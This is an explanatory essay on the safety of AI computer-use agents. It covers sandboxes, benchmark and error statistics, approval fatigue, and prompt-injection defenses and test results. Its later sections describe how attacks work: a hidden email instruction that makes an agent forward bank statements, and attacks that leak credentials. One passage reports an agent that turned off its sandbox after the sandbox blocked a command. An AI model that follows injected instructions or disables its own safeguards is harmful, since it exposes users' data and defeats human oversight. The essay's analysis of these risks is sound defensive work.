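Anthropic states that computer use "requires" a sandboxed environment, but it can't confirm from the API data that a developer is using one, because the API receives only screenshots and short text results. Whenever a developer turns on the tool, the API also adds text to the model's instructions saying that the model has access to a sandboxed computing environment, even if the developer has connected it to a laptop full of private files.

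At the 2024 launch, Anthropic required a beta label in every computer-use request, a small barrier that at least made developers acknowledge they were using an unfinished feature. The current version of the tool doesn't require the label. The documentation still contains the warnings, but a developer who starts from someone else's code may never see them.

An AI company that required the same sandbox and confirmations for everyone would block many legitimate uses. A software tester may want an agent to delete files, and a company may want one to work overnight, when nobody is available to confirm its actions.

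### Are developers more careful than consumers?

Anthropic's case for releasing to developers first assumes that developers will add guardrails that consumers would not. Developers do have some advantages, since they can test an agent on fake accounts and fix a fault once for all their users. A business can also lose customers if its agent misbehaves.

However, developers have reasons to remove safeguards. Every pause slows the product, and an agent that waits for approval can't work overnight. The data at risk often belongs to someone else. A developer's bad decision also affects everyone who uses the program, rather than mostly the person who made it.

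Posts on OpenAI's forum show these pressures. The developer who wanted the model to ignore the safety check had asked it to operate Windows directly and later received a warning about malicious instructions. In *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present*, another developer reported that the model asked for the user's confirmation outside the API's formal checks, so the program couldn't answer and got stuck. A developer in that position might reasonably want to follow the safety advice and still be tempted to work around it.

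Some people who use the API are hardly developers. ClawHub's *Gemini Computer Use* describes a ready-made script that lets Google's model operate a browser. The script asks for confirmation when the API requires it, which is better than Google's own sample function. But the page leaves it to whoever installs the script to run it in a sandbox and avoid a browser profile with logged-in accounts, and advises them to inspect the code for a possible bug. That person takes on a developer's responsibilities but may not have a developer's skills.

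These examples show how safeguards get lost, but not how often. People post on forums when something breaks, so careful developers whose programs work are largely missing from the evidence. The AI companies could produce much better figures on how careful developers are. They could measure how long each program takes to acknowledge a safety check, since a person can't read a warning and reply within a fraction of a second. Anthropic could also report how many customers have asked it to turn off the scans.

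The assumption is therefore plausible for a company with security staff and much weaker for a hobbyist with a downloaded script. If an API is open to both, the companies' skill benefits only their own products. Safe defaults would help everyone else. The single command that Willison ran on launch day set up a container, so the easiest way to start was also a safe one. A default like this probably helps a hasty developer more than a warning does.

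### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

Contracts give the developer much of the responsibility. In return for access, the developer agrees to the AI company's terms, including its usage policy. If the developer breaks the rules, the AI company can cut off access, but this doesn't compensate an employee whose private files leaked. Her claim would depend on her agreement with the developer or her employer, and on the law where she lives.

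The EU AI Act divides duties by role. As providers of general-purpose AI models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google must give the firms that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A developer that sells an expense agent under its own name is the provider of an AI system, and an employer that uses the agent is a deployer.

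The Act's most demanding rules on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight apply to high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose. It treats the monitoring and evaluation of workers as high-risk, so an agent that examines employees' expense claims to judge their conduct might qualify. An agent that only fills in expense forms probably doesn't, so the Act leaves its developer to decide whether to run it in a container, limit it to a list of permitted sites or require confirmation before it clicks Submit.

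An AI company that sells its own desktop agent provides both the model and the system. If it releases the model through an API instead, a developer usually becomes the provider of the system. This gives some support to critics who say that an API release shifts the burden of safety onto others, and so does the companies' documentation. Microsoft warns that computer use carries "user responsibility" as well as security and privacy risks, and OpenAI tells developers that their application is responsible for the session, its permissions and the cleanup afterwards.

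Part of this shift is reasonable because the developer knows which accounts the agent needs and what each button does. On one expense website, Submit sends a claim to a manager for review, while on another it might trigger a payment. OpenAI can't reliably tell the two apart from a screenshot, but the developer can find out and limit what the agent's account can do. If a rule made the AI company responsible for every click, the company would often lack the information to fulfill that duty.

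The criticism is stronger where the AI company could do the work once for everybody. Google could turn on its injection scan by default and let developers with a good reason turn it off, as Anthropic does. It could also make its sample function wait for an answer, which would take only a few lines of code. Leaving these safeguards to each developer saves the AI company little work, and some developers will get them wrong.

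The employee is the least able to judge any of this. She can consent to the risks, but she can't inspect the container or find out whether the program acknowledges safety checks automatically. Her consent would mean more if the developer had to tell her which accounts and sites the agent can reach and which actions it will always ask her about.

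## Mistakes, supervision and the number of users

Amodei gave Claude's mistakes as a reason to start with developers. Models have become much more reliable since 2024, which weakens that reason. But a consumer release increases the number of tasks and relies on ordinary users to catch the remaining mistakes.

### Scores on OSWorld

The OSWorld benchmark has the longest public record of progress in computer use. The original paper, *OSWorld*, describes 369 tasks in web and desktop software, each with a script that checks the result. People completed about 72% of them, within the range Anthropic cited when it launched computer use.

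Claude scored 14.9% in October 2024 with the standard limit of 15 steps per task. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reports that the score rose to 22.0% after Anthropic raised the limit to 50 steps and improved its instructions to the model. OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model it offered to developers in March 2025. The later scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official table kept by the OSWorld team.

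| Date | Model | Tasks completed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 14.9% | Up to 15 steps |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22.0% | Up to 50 steps |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's computer-use model | 38.1% | OpenAI's own figure |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's computer-use model | 31.3% | Revised benchmark, up to 50 steps |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | Revised benchmark, up to 100 steps |
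| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Revised benchmark, up to 100 steps |

A system that combines a model with additional software and can write code has reached 90.2%.

The benchmark changed during this period. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the OSWorld team updated most of the instructions and scoring scripts in July 2025 and has since changed about another 10% of the instructions. Fixing a broken task can raise a score even if the model hasn't improved. Scores also depend on the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks when limited to 15 steps and 62.9% when limited to 100.

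A score above 72% doesn't mean a model is better at office work than a person. The human testers were college students who took the original version of the test, and Epoch AI suspects that some had to learn unfamiliar programs during the test. Most tasks are also short, such as adding page numbers to a document. Nearly half need little or no clicking, because the model can type commands or write a script instead.

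*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on the older benchmark, fully completed 20.6% of them. With partial credit, it scored 54.8%.

One of the new tasks is to file an expense claim. The agent has to find receipts in an email inbox, match them to bank charges, look up the employee's details in an old report and adjust its plan when a new email arrives. If the evidence conflicts, it should ask the user before it submits anything. Claude Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence but got details of the daily allowance and the attachments wrong.

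Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly since then. Steel, whose leaderboard collects published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% for full completion, though Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run. Meta reported the next-best full completion rate, 32.0%, for Muse Spark 1.3. OpenAI reported 72.6% with partial credit for GPT-6 Astra. Partial credit is useful for comparing models, but partly correct work can still be unusable, such as an expense claim with the right dates and the wrong total.

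### Why a success rate does not give the rate of harm

Suppose a cautious agent that files expenses fails 30 tasks in 100, but each time it stops and tells the employee that it is stuck. A bolder agent fails 10, but in three of those it sends an employee's hotel bill to the wrong person. The bolder agent would score higher on a benchmark but do more harm.

OSWorld can also count a run as successful when the agent caused harm, because it checks only the final state of the computer, not the steps along the way. Yuan and colleagues added checks for side effects to some tasks in their newer benchmark. One agent uploaded a software project, as the user had asked, but exposed a secret login key stored in one of the files. Another agent repeatedly force-closed an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

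Benchmarks also wrongly mark some runs as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failed. They found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong, either because the scoring script rejected a correct answer or because the task was broken. For OSWorld, 10 of 57 verdicts were wrong. They didn't examine any runs marked as successful, so their audit can't show whether the overall scores are too low or too high.

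Dong and colleagues also found that poor planning and failure to check results caused more of the genuine failures than wrong clicks did. These planning and checking errors can be hard for a user to spot. A wrong click may open an unexpected window, but an agent that misunderstands the company's travel policy can produce an expense claim that looks fine but is for the wrong amount.

To estimate harm, a company has to count mistakes on everyday tasks and record how hard each one is to undo. OpenAI published a small count of this kind in January 2025.

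### OpenAI's count of serious mistakes

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for its first browser agent, describes a test with 100 prompts. They resembled the tasks that OpenAI expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The company tested the model without its safeguards, and it made 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

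- The agent sent an email to the wrong person.
- In two cases, it removed labels from many emails at once.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item in a food delivery.

Even these five differ greatly in how much harm they could do. The wrong dinner is an annoyance, while a missed dose of medication could make someone ill.

The sample is also small. If the 100 tasks had been a random sample of real use, five serious errors would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11% for the true rate. But OpenAI chose the tasks, so the rate among real users could fall outside that range.

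OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. The company says confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

Later results changed little. In May, OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for a new version of the agent. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported 91.0% for its successor and said the true figure was probably higher because of flaws in the test. It also listed the May version at 92.1% rather than 94%, so small differences between these figures mean little.

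The results were better for the most consequential actions. In the July test, the agent asked before every financial transaction, every change to document permissions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Neither of the later reports repeats the count of mistakes on everyday tasks in its section on that risk, so the published figures don't show whether the agent also made fewer mistakes.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at the 90% reduction. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the model asks and the user notices what is wrong. If the model asks 92% of the time, the user would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes shown to her (0.90 / 0.92) for confirmations to prevent 90% of all mistakes.

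Someone who catches only half would prevent 46% of the mistakes, so five serious errors per 100 tasks would fall to 2.7 instead of 0.5. Even if the model always asked, 2.5 would remain, so the user's attention matters much more than the last few points of recall.

### Small error rates and large numbers

In a long task, even a low error rate per step can cause frequent failures. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. The table gives results for 50 steps and for 318, the average number that Claude Opus 4.7 took on OSWorld 2.0 when it performed one action at a time.

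| Success rate per step | 50-step task | 318-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 73% |

The formula is too pessimistic because real agents can notice a missed click and try again. Their errors also tend to come in groups, as they did in Mollick's computer game, so the same number of errors affects fewer tasks.

Long tasks can make each step harder. Yuan and colleagues found that agents forgot details they had gathered early on and spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. An expense agent could read a hotel bill correctly and still enter the wrong amount 200 steps later.

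The number of tasks matters as well as their length. If OpenAI's figures are correct, confirmations reduce serious errors from five per 100 tasks to 0.5. The table shows how many serious errors this would mean at two levels of use, and how that number changes if the rate before confirmations is anywhere from 2% to 11%.

| Tasks per day | Serious errors per day | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 20 to 110 |
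| 10 million | 50,000 | 20,000 to 110,000 |

This calculation shows how much a company would have to improve an agent to offset a large increase in use. To keep serious errors at 50 a day with 10 million daily tasks, the agent could make only one in every 200,000 tasks. The calculation isn't a forecast for current products. Newer models are more capable than the one OpenAI tested, but people also give them longer tasks and more access.

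The risk to each user doesn't depend on how many other people use the agent. At 0.5 serious errors per 100 tasks, someone who runs one task a day should expect nearly two a year. The benefits also grow with use, so 50,000 errors a day could be acceptable if most were wrong dinner orders and the agent saved millions of people time.

A small release can expose common faults before they cause many errors. A fault that occurs in one task out of 1,000 would cause about 10 errors a day at 10,000 daily tasks, which may be enough for the company to notice a pattern. At 10 million daily tasks, it would cause about 10,000 errors on the first day. But a small release is a poor way to discover rare faults. At 10,000 tasks a day, a fault that occurs once in every million tasks would take an average of 100 days to appear.

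Releasing computer use through an API doesn't guarantee that it will have few users at first, because a single developer can run an agent for thousands of customers. An AI company that wants to limit the number of errors has to limit the number of users or tasks directly.

### Approval fatigue

The 90% figure depends on people reading the confirmations. Many stop reading them after approving a large number of requests, a problem known as approval fatigue.

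*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found problems with user review in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do. For instance, a user might approve a routine-looking command to run a setup script without knowing what the script contains. Like the forum posts in the previous section, these reports don't show how often supervision fails.

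Consumers often approved software requests without considering them long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes research in which few people paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation, and people accepted familiar-looking consent boxes out of habit. Agents make this harder because the request may not include the information needed to judge the action. For example, a request to press Submit looks harmless to an employee who can't see that the agent entered the wrong hotel bill ten steps earlier.

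An agent's speed also makes it harder to supervise. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users have to judge each step and foresee its consequences while pursuing their own goals, and they often can't keep up. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0. Few people will spend that long watching an agent file an expense claim, especially if they could do it themselves in less time.

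*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users' repeated approvals of an agent's actions may come from fatigue, habit or pressure to finish the work rather than trust. This is a problem for products that learn from past choices. If an employee clicks Allow 40 times because she is late for a meeting, such a product might stop asking for her approval.

Usage data are more encouraging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some people may move from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a better use of their attention, but more interruptions don't prove that they catch more of the serious mistakes.

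Companies have tried to reduce the number of permission requests by having another model review the agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that this was often the only alternative to constant requests, and that users had little or no control over the reviewer. Automated review also makes mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with deliberately ambiguous instructions in which automated systems missed some actions that went too far.

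OpenAI took a different approach with Operator, which paused on sensitive websites such as email services when the user became inactive or left the page. This "watch mode" could keep users at the screen but couldn't make them pay attention, and it took away much of the benefit of having an agent.

A more promising approach is to ask the user less often, and only about actions that are hard to undo. Eight of Operator's 13 errors were easy to reverse, so asking the user to confirm each of those actions would have taken up attention for little benefit. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether the user can undo an action. For the expense claim, one request before Submit could show the three amounts beside the receipts. The employee would be more likely to spot an error there than in 50 requests to approve a click.

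### Can reliability alone justify local control?

Higher reliability probably does make people supervise less. If an agent makes a serious error in one task out of 20, someone who gives it five tasks a day will see an error about every four days and learn to check its work. If it makes one in 1,000 tasks, the same person may go 200 days without seeing any, and checking will feel like a waste of time. The Singapore Consensus cites a similar finding from Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, that more autonomous agents are harder to oversee casually and give users a reason to try less.

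The rate of uncaught errors is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the user misses, so less supervision can cancel out an improvement in the model.

| Serious errors by the agent | Share the user misses | Uncaught serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per 100 tasks | 10% | 0.5 per 100 tasks |
| 1 per 100 tasks | 50% | 0.5 per 100 tasks |
| 0.1 per 100 tasks | 100% | 0.1 per 100 tasks |

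These numbers are hypothetical. In the middle row, the agent is five times more reliable, but the user is no safer because she has stopped checking half of its work, though she has gained time. In the last row, the agent is reliable enough that she is safer even if she checks nothing. Better reliability can therefore make up for less checking, but only if reliability improves faster than checking declines.

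For some tasks, that may be enough to justify local control. A person who has a backup of her photos could reasonably let a fairly reliable agent sort them while she does something else. Even careful human assistants make mistakes, and people still give them access to their files and email, so an AI agent shouldn't have to be perfect either.

However, a more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, but each one can still do as much damage. In the container from the previous section, an expense agent that misreads a hotel bill can spoil a draft. With local control, it could misunderstand and delete the original receipts or email them to a client. If the user has stopped watching because the agent is usually right, nobody may notice the mistake until it is too late to fix.

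A company that offers local control to consumers therefore needs other protections, such as backups, blocked applications and a clear confirmation before any action the user can't undo. It should also measure serious errors among ordinary users who supervise the agent as little as they normally would, because a test with attentive staff would make the product look safer than it is.

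## Hostile instructions on the screen

An agent's accidental mistakes are mostly minor because nobody chooses them, but an attacker who uses a prompt injection can choose the most harmful action the agent can take. Tests of everyday errors can't measure this risk. Users who have stopped watching because the agent is usually right are easier targets.

### Why a model mistakes content for commands

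Ordinary software keeps its instructions apart from the material it works on. If an email contains the words "delete everything", a mail program displays them and deletes nothing. A language model doesn't separate the two as firmly. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of the screen all reach it as input, and it is trained to act on requests in plain language. AI companies mark which parts come from the user and train the model to give them priority, which makes it less likely to follow instructions on the screen but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

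The model can't ignore every instruction it finds on a screen. An expense website might have a note asking for a receipt with every claim over $25, and the model should comply. An email asking it to send the receipts to a new address can look just as routine, even if an attacker wrote it. To tell them apart, the model has to judge who wrote each instruction and whether the user would want it followed.

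### What an attacker needs

The harm depends on the agent's exposure to untrusted text, its access to private data and its power to act. An attacker needs all three to steal data. An attack can't begin unless the agent reads something the attacker wrote. If the agent can act but has no private data, the attacker might still get it to delete files or spend money. If it has private data but can't send anything out, the attacker can't steal the data, though the agent could still give the user a false answer.

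Browsers increase the risk from hostile instructions. Anthropic explained in November 2025 that any page, advertisement or embedded document could carry an attack, and that a browser agent can follow links, fill in forms and download files. The user is often also logged in to several accounts.

An AI company can reduce these factors without improving the model. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, in July 2025, it turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker couldn't extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user. OpenAI also restricted which files the agent's command line could fetch from the internet.

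### One malicious email on two computers

Suppose an attacker sends the employee an email that looks like a hotel bill but contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward her bank statements to an outside address and then continue with the expense claim. Assume the model follows them.

In the developer's container from the earlier example, most of the attack fails. The employee would first have to mistake the fake bill for a real one and select it. The model would then find no bank statements and no way to reach the outside address. The attacker could still spoil the draft, but the employee might notice when she reviews it.

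Under local control, the agent searches the mailbox itself, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the employee. The agent opens the fake bill, finds the bank statements in another folder and sends them from her account. She has already approved the mail program, so she may not see another permission request unless the model or a safety check pauses the task. The agent then files a correct claim for the real receipts, so she may not discover the theft for weeks.

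In the first case, the same email therefore leaves her with a draft that takes a few minutes to correct, but in the second, the attacker gets her financial records, including her account numbers, and nobody can undo that.

A hosted browser offers partial protection. Google runs Gemini's browsing on isolated machines in its cloud, which protects the user's laptop, but Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* acknowledges that the agent still has to process untrusted content there. If an employee has signed in to her mailbox in that browser, an attacker can target her email but not the files on her laptop.

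### OpenAI's early measurements

OpenAI tested Operator in January 2025 on 31 scenarios that had each defeated an earlier version of the model. It reported that the model was susceptible 62% of the time without safeguards, 47% with written instructions alone, and 23% in its final version.

These results don't give the success rate of a typical attack. OpenAI chose scenarios it knew were difficult, and not all of them were dangerous. When staff reviewed the final results, they found only one truly concerning case. But OpenAI had a chance to train the model against these weaknesses, so an unfamiliar attack might have worked more often.

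Later models improved on average, but one did worse than its predecessor against a serious form of attack. In May 2025, OpenAI reported 20% for a new version of Operator. ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of the tests with its visual browser, but it resisted only 78% of attempts to steal information already in the conversation. When the attack required it to fetch the private data first, it resisted 67% of attempts, compared with 75% for the previous version of Operator. These tests covered the model without its other protections.

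Operator's main protection was a monitor, a separate model that examined the screen and paused the task if it detected a possible prompt injection. In a test with 77 attacks, the monitor caught all but one, a borderline attempt that Operator did not act on. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.

OpenAI could update the monitor quickly, which is an advantage over retraining the main model. After testers discovered new attacks in one session, the company raised the detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. But until the testers found the problem, the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks in the test.

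### Why most alarms would be false

Flagging 46 of 13,704 harmless screens gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.34%. This seems low, but an agent looks at many screens. If alarms on different screens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with 50 screens is:

1 − (1 − 46/13,704)⁵⁰ ≈ 15%

The real share of interrupted tasks could be lower because false alarms probably cluster on certain websites. Five false alarms on one badly designed page, for example, would interrupt only one task.

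The larger problem is that hostile screens may be rare. The table shows what the monitor would do with 10 million screens if one in 100,000 contained an attack.

| Type of screen | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 33,600 |

Only about 0.3% of the alarms, or one in 340, would be real. OpenAI reported that 90% of the monitor's alarms were correct in its test with the 77 attacks, but attacks made up a much larger share of that test. If one screen in 1,000 were hostile, about 23% of alarms would be real.

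Users who see hundreds of false alarms learn to dismiss them, the same approval fatigue that weakens confirmations. A company could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks. The company could also handle alarms without stopping the user's work. In Claude in Chrome, the current name of Anthropic's browser extension, detectors called probes scan web content, and an alarm first warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion. Claude asks the user only if it thinks it needs to. A false alarm then disrupts the user much less, but the user's safety depends more on Claude's judgment.

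### The Claude for Chrome pilot

In August 2025, Anthropic began testing the extension, then called Claude for Chrome, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic sought testers who were comfortable with Claude taking actions in their browsers and whose computers weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Testers could control which sites Claude used, and Claude asked for approval before publishing content, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked Claude from sites for financial services, adult content and pirated content.

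Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports the results of 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email posing as a request from the employer's security team led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. With the safeguards, Claude recognized the email as a likely phishing attempt.

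Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, including instructions in parts of a page that people can't see. The safeguards reduced the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to zero. This was a small set of attacks that Anthropic had specifically worked on, so the result is weaker evidence about new ones.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents was a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also noted that the default settings required users to be much more involved than the autonomous mode Anthropic tested. His objection is a strong argument against a wide release in autonomous mode. If attacks like those in the test reached a million such agents, about 112,000 would succeed. With 1,000 testers who approved risky actions, Anthropic could limit the damage while it looked for weaknesses.

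In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. By then it had a tougher test, in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with no safeguards around the model, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. Anthropic still described a rate of 1% as a meaningful risk.

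The extension later became available on every paid plan, with fewer restrictions. By default, Claude can now approve actions it considers safe instead of asking about each one. It asks for permission to use financial sites, which Anthropic blocked in the pilot. Anthropic has therefore used some of the improvement in security to make the product more convenient.

### Results against stronger and repeated attacks

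Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that none of the attacks in the company's original test worked against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic retired the test and got stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses.

On the new test, attacks against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available in November 2025 succeeded 16.7% of the time, about 12 times the rate Anthropic had reported that month. Changes in the test settings and grading may explain some of the difference, but the comparison shows how much a success rate depends on the quality of the attacks. Users in November could not have known that better attackers would find so many more weaknesses.

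Newer models and safeguards performed better. Attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards. With the probes and a second check on each action, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. Against Fable 5, 0.3% succeeded, all in scenarios that Anthropic judged low-severity. The second check blocks any action that doesn't match the user's original request. For the expense agent, it could block an email to a stranger even if nothing had detected the hidden text. It would help less if the attacker only wanted to change an amount on the form, because the employee had asked the agent to enter amounts.

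Attackers can also keep trying. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts broke through 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a developer can't use results from a coding agent to judge one that reads the screen.

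The security firm Gray Swan also gives attackers several attempts. The Decoder reports the firm's results for Opus 4.5 in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and for newer models in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface, no safeguards | Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, no safeguards | Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% |
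| Graphical interface, with safeguards | Opus 4.6 | 200 | 57.1% |
| Gray Swan | Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan | Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan | Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% |
| Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan | Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |

Gray Swan may have changed its test between Opus 4.5 and the later models, so the fall from 33.6% to 2.0% may not be entirely due to better resistance. The results for Opus 4.5 also show that attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If each attempt had a separate 4.7% chance of success, at least one in 100 would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), but the actual figure was 63%.

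Sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing, although outside a test each attempt has to reach the agent, and repeated failures may alert the AI company. An attacker can also practice on their own agent and then send the version that works to everyone else. An average success rate across many attacks therefore understates the danger.

Resistance to injection attacks has continued to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, which could limit the damage from a successful attack.

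Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in good results, though it also published the bad ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Google supplements detection with fixed rules outside the model that limit which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to, because "no detector catches every injection attempt".

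### What outside researchers found

Outside researchers usually look for any attack that works, so their findings can be alarming even when a company's average attack success rate is low. For example, the same-origin policy in web browsers normally prevents one site from reading another site's data, but an agent that can use both sites can get around it. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with agents. In four of them, instructions injected into one page could make the agent read data from other sites.

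*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm LayerX got several AI browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to leak login details. Both Atlas and Comet are available to consumers.

Products for developers have similar problems. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes flaws that the firm Forever Security found in browsers built into five coding tools. In three of the tools, opening one malicious file could expose other files on the developer's computer, including the keys to cloud accounts. These were mostly ordinary security flaws in browsers that the companies had adapted for AI, but one attack on Cursor used a hidden command. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned off the sandbox and tried again. The attack needed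 the developer's approval and didn't work every time, but a sandbox is weak protection if the agent can turn it off.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because their products ask developers whether they trust a project before opening it. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that the tools are unusable without that trust, so everyone grants it. If he is right, developers click through warnings much as consumers do, and their computers may hold more valuable login details. Cursor and GitHub Copilot received fixes, but Codex and VS Code still had none on October 29.

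### How much a developer stage helps

Releasing computer use to developers first does little to stop a model from treating on-screen content as commands. It can reduce the number of ordinary people whose accounts an attacker could reach, and developers can greatly limit the harm if they use containers. It also gives the AI company time to build better defenses.

Some developers will connect the model to a computer full of private files. When OpenAI released Operator's model through its API in March 2025, it warned that developers could use the model outside a browser. There, the agent could encounter prompt injections in more ways, and a successful one could do more harm. OpenAI offered a ready-made container and carried over Operator's injection check, but developers could ignore both. At that time, the API gave some users more dangerous access than OpenAI's consumer product did.

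Developers don't always get the best protection first. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that its new browser extension, with safeguards, was less vulnerable than the computer-use tool developers had been using for ten months. When OpenAI gave Operator a new model in May 2025, the API stayed on the old one. The new model was only slightly less susceptible to hostile instructions, at 20% against 23%, but a company that wants developers to deal with the risks first should give them its best defenses as soon as it has them.

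Seeing few attacks during the developer stage is weak evidence that consumers will be safe. Criminals have little reason to attack a few test agents in containers with fake accounts, but much more once millions of agents can read their users' email. Paid red-teamers can supply some of the missing attacks, and Anthropic adds successful attacks from them and from real-world monitoring to Claude's training data. But the jump in the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 shows that even a careful company can underestimate a better attacker.

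The risk remains when a developer's finished product reads the open web. If the expense agent has to find missing invoices on hotel websites, the developer can no longer limit it to one trusted site. A malicious page on one hotel's site could then reach the agents of every customer who stayed there. The container still protects the employee's laptop, but not the receipts and accounts the developer has put inside it. The developer also can't assume that Anthropic's best results apply, because those came from Anthropic's own extension with its probes and action checks.

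The developer could split the task between two agents. One would search hotel websites without access to private data, and the program would accept only a date, an amount and an invoice number from it. The other would enter these in the expense form without seeing the hotel's page. A malicious page could still supply a false amount, but it couldn't pass a command to the agent with access to the employee's account. This design is less flexible, because a person would have to handle any invoice that doesn't fit the three fields.

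An assistant that answers email is harder to divide in this way. It has to read messages from strangers, use private information in its replies and send them, so the task requires all three conditions for data theft. The developer can limit whom the assistant can write to or ask the user to approve every message. If customers want an assistant that replies to strangers without asking for approval, their safety depends on the model and the automated checks, whether they bought it from a developer or the AI company.

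## The opposite order: a consumer product first, the API second

OpenAI released computer use to consumers first, the opposite of Anthropic's order. On January 23, 2025, it released Operator to U.S. subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. Operator used a hosted browser, so the model never controlled a subscriber's own computer. Selected API developers got the same model on March 11, 47 days later.

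Both companies presented their order as the careful one. Amodei said Anthropic started with an API partly to avoid giving an error-prone model control of consumers' computers. OpenAI said it was "starting small" with Operator and would expand access once it was confident the agent was safe and usable at scale. When OpenAI opened the API, it published a list of risks the API added.

### What a company can control when it owns the interface

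Several of Operator's safeguards worked because OpenAI ran both the browser and the web page where the user followed the agent's work. One was takeover mode. If Operator had reached the expense website's login page while filing the claim, it would have asked the employee to take over the browser and type her password. OpenAI would not have taken screenshots or collected what she entered while she was in control. An API can't offer this by itself because the developer supplies the browser, though a careful developer can build something similar.

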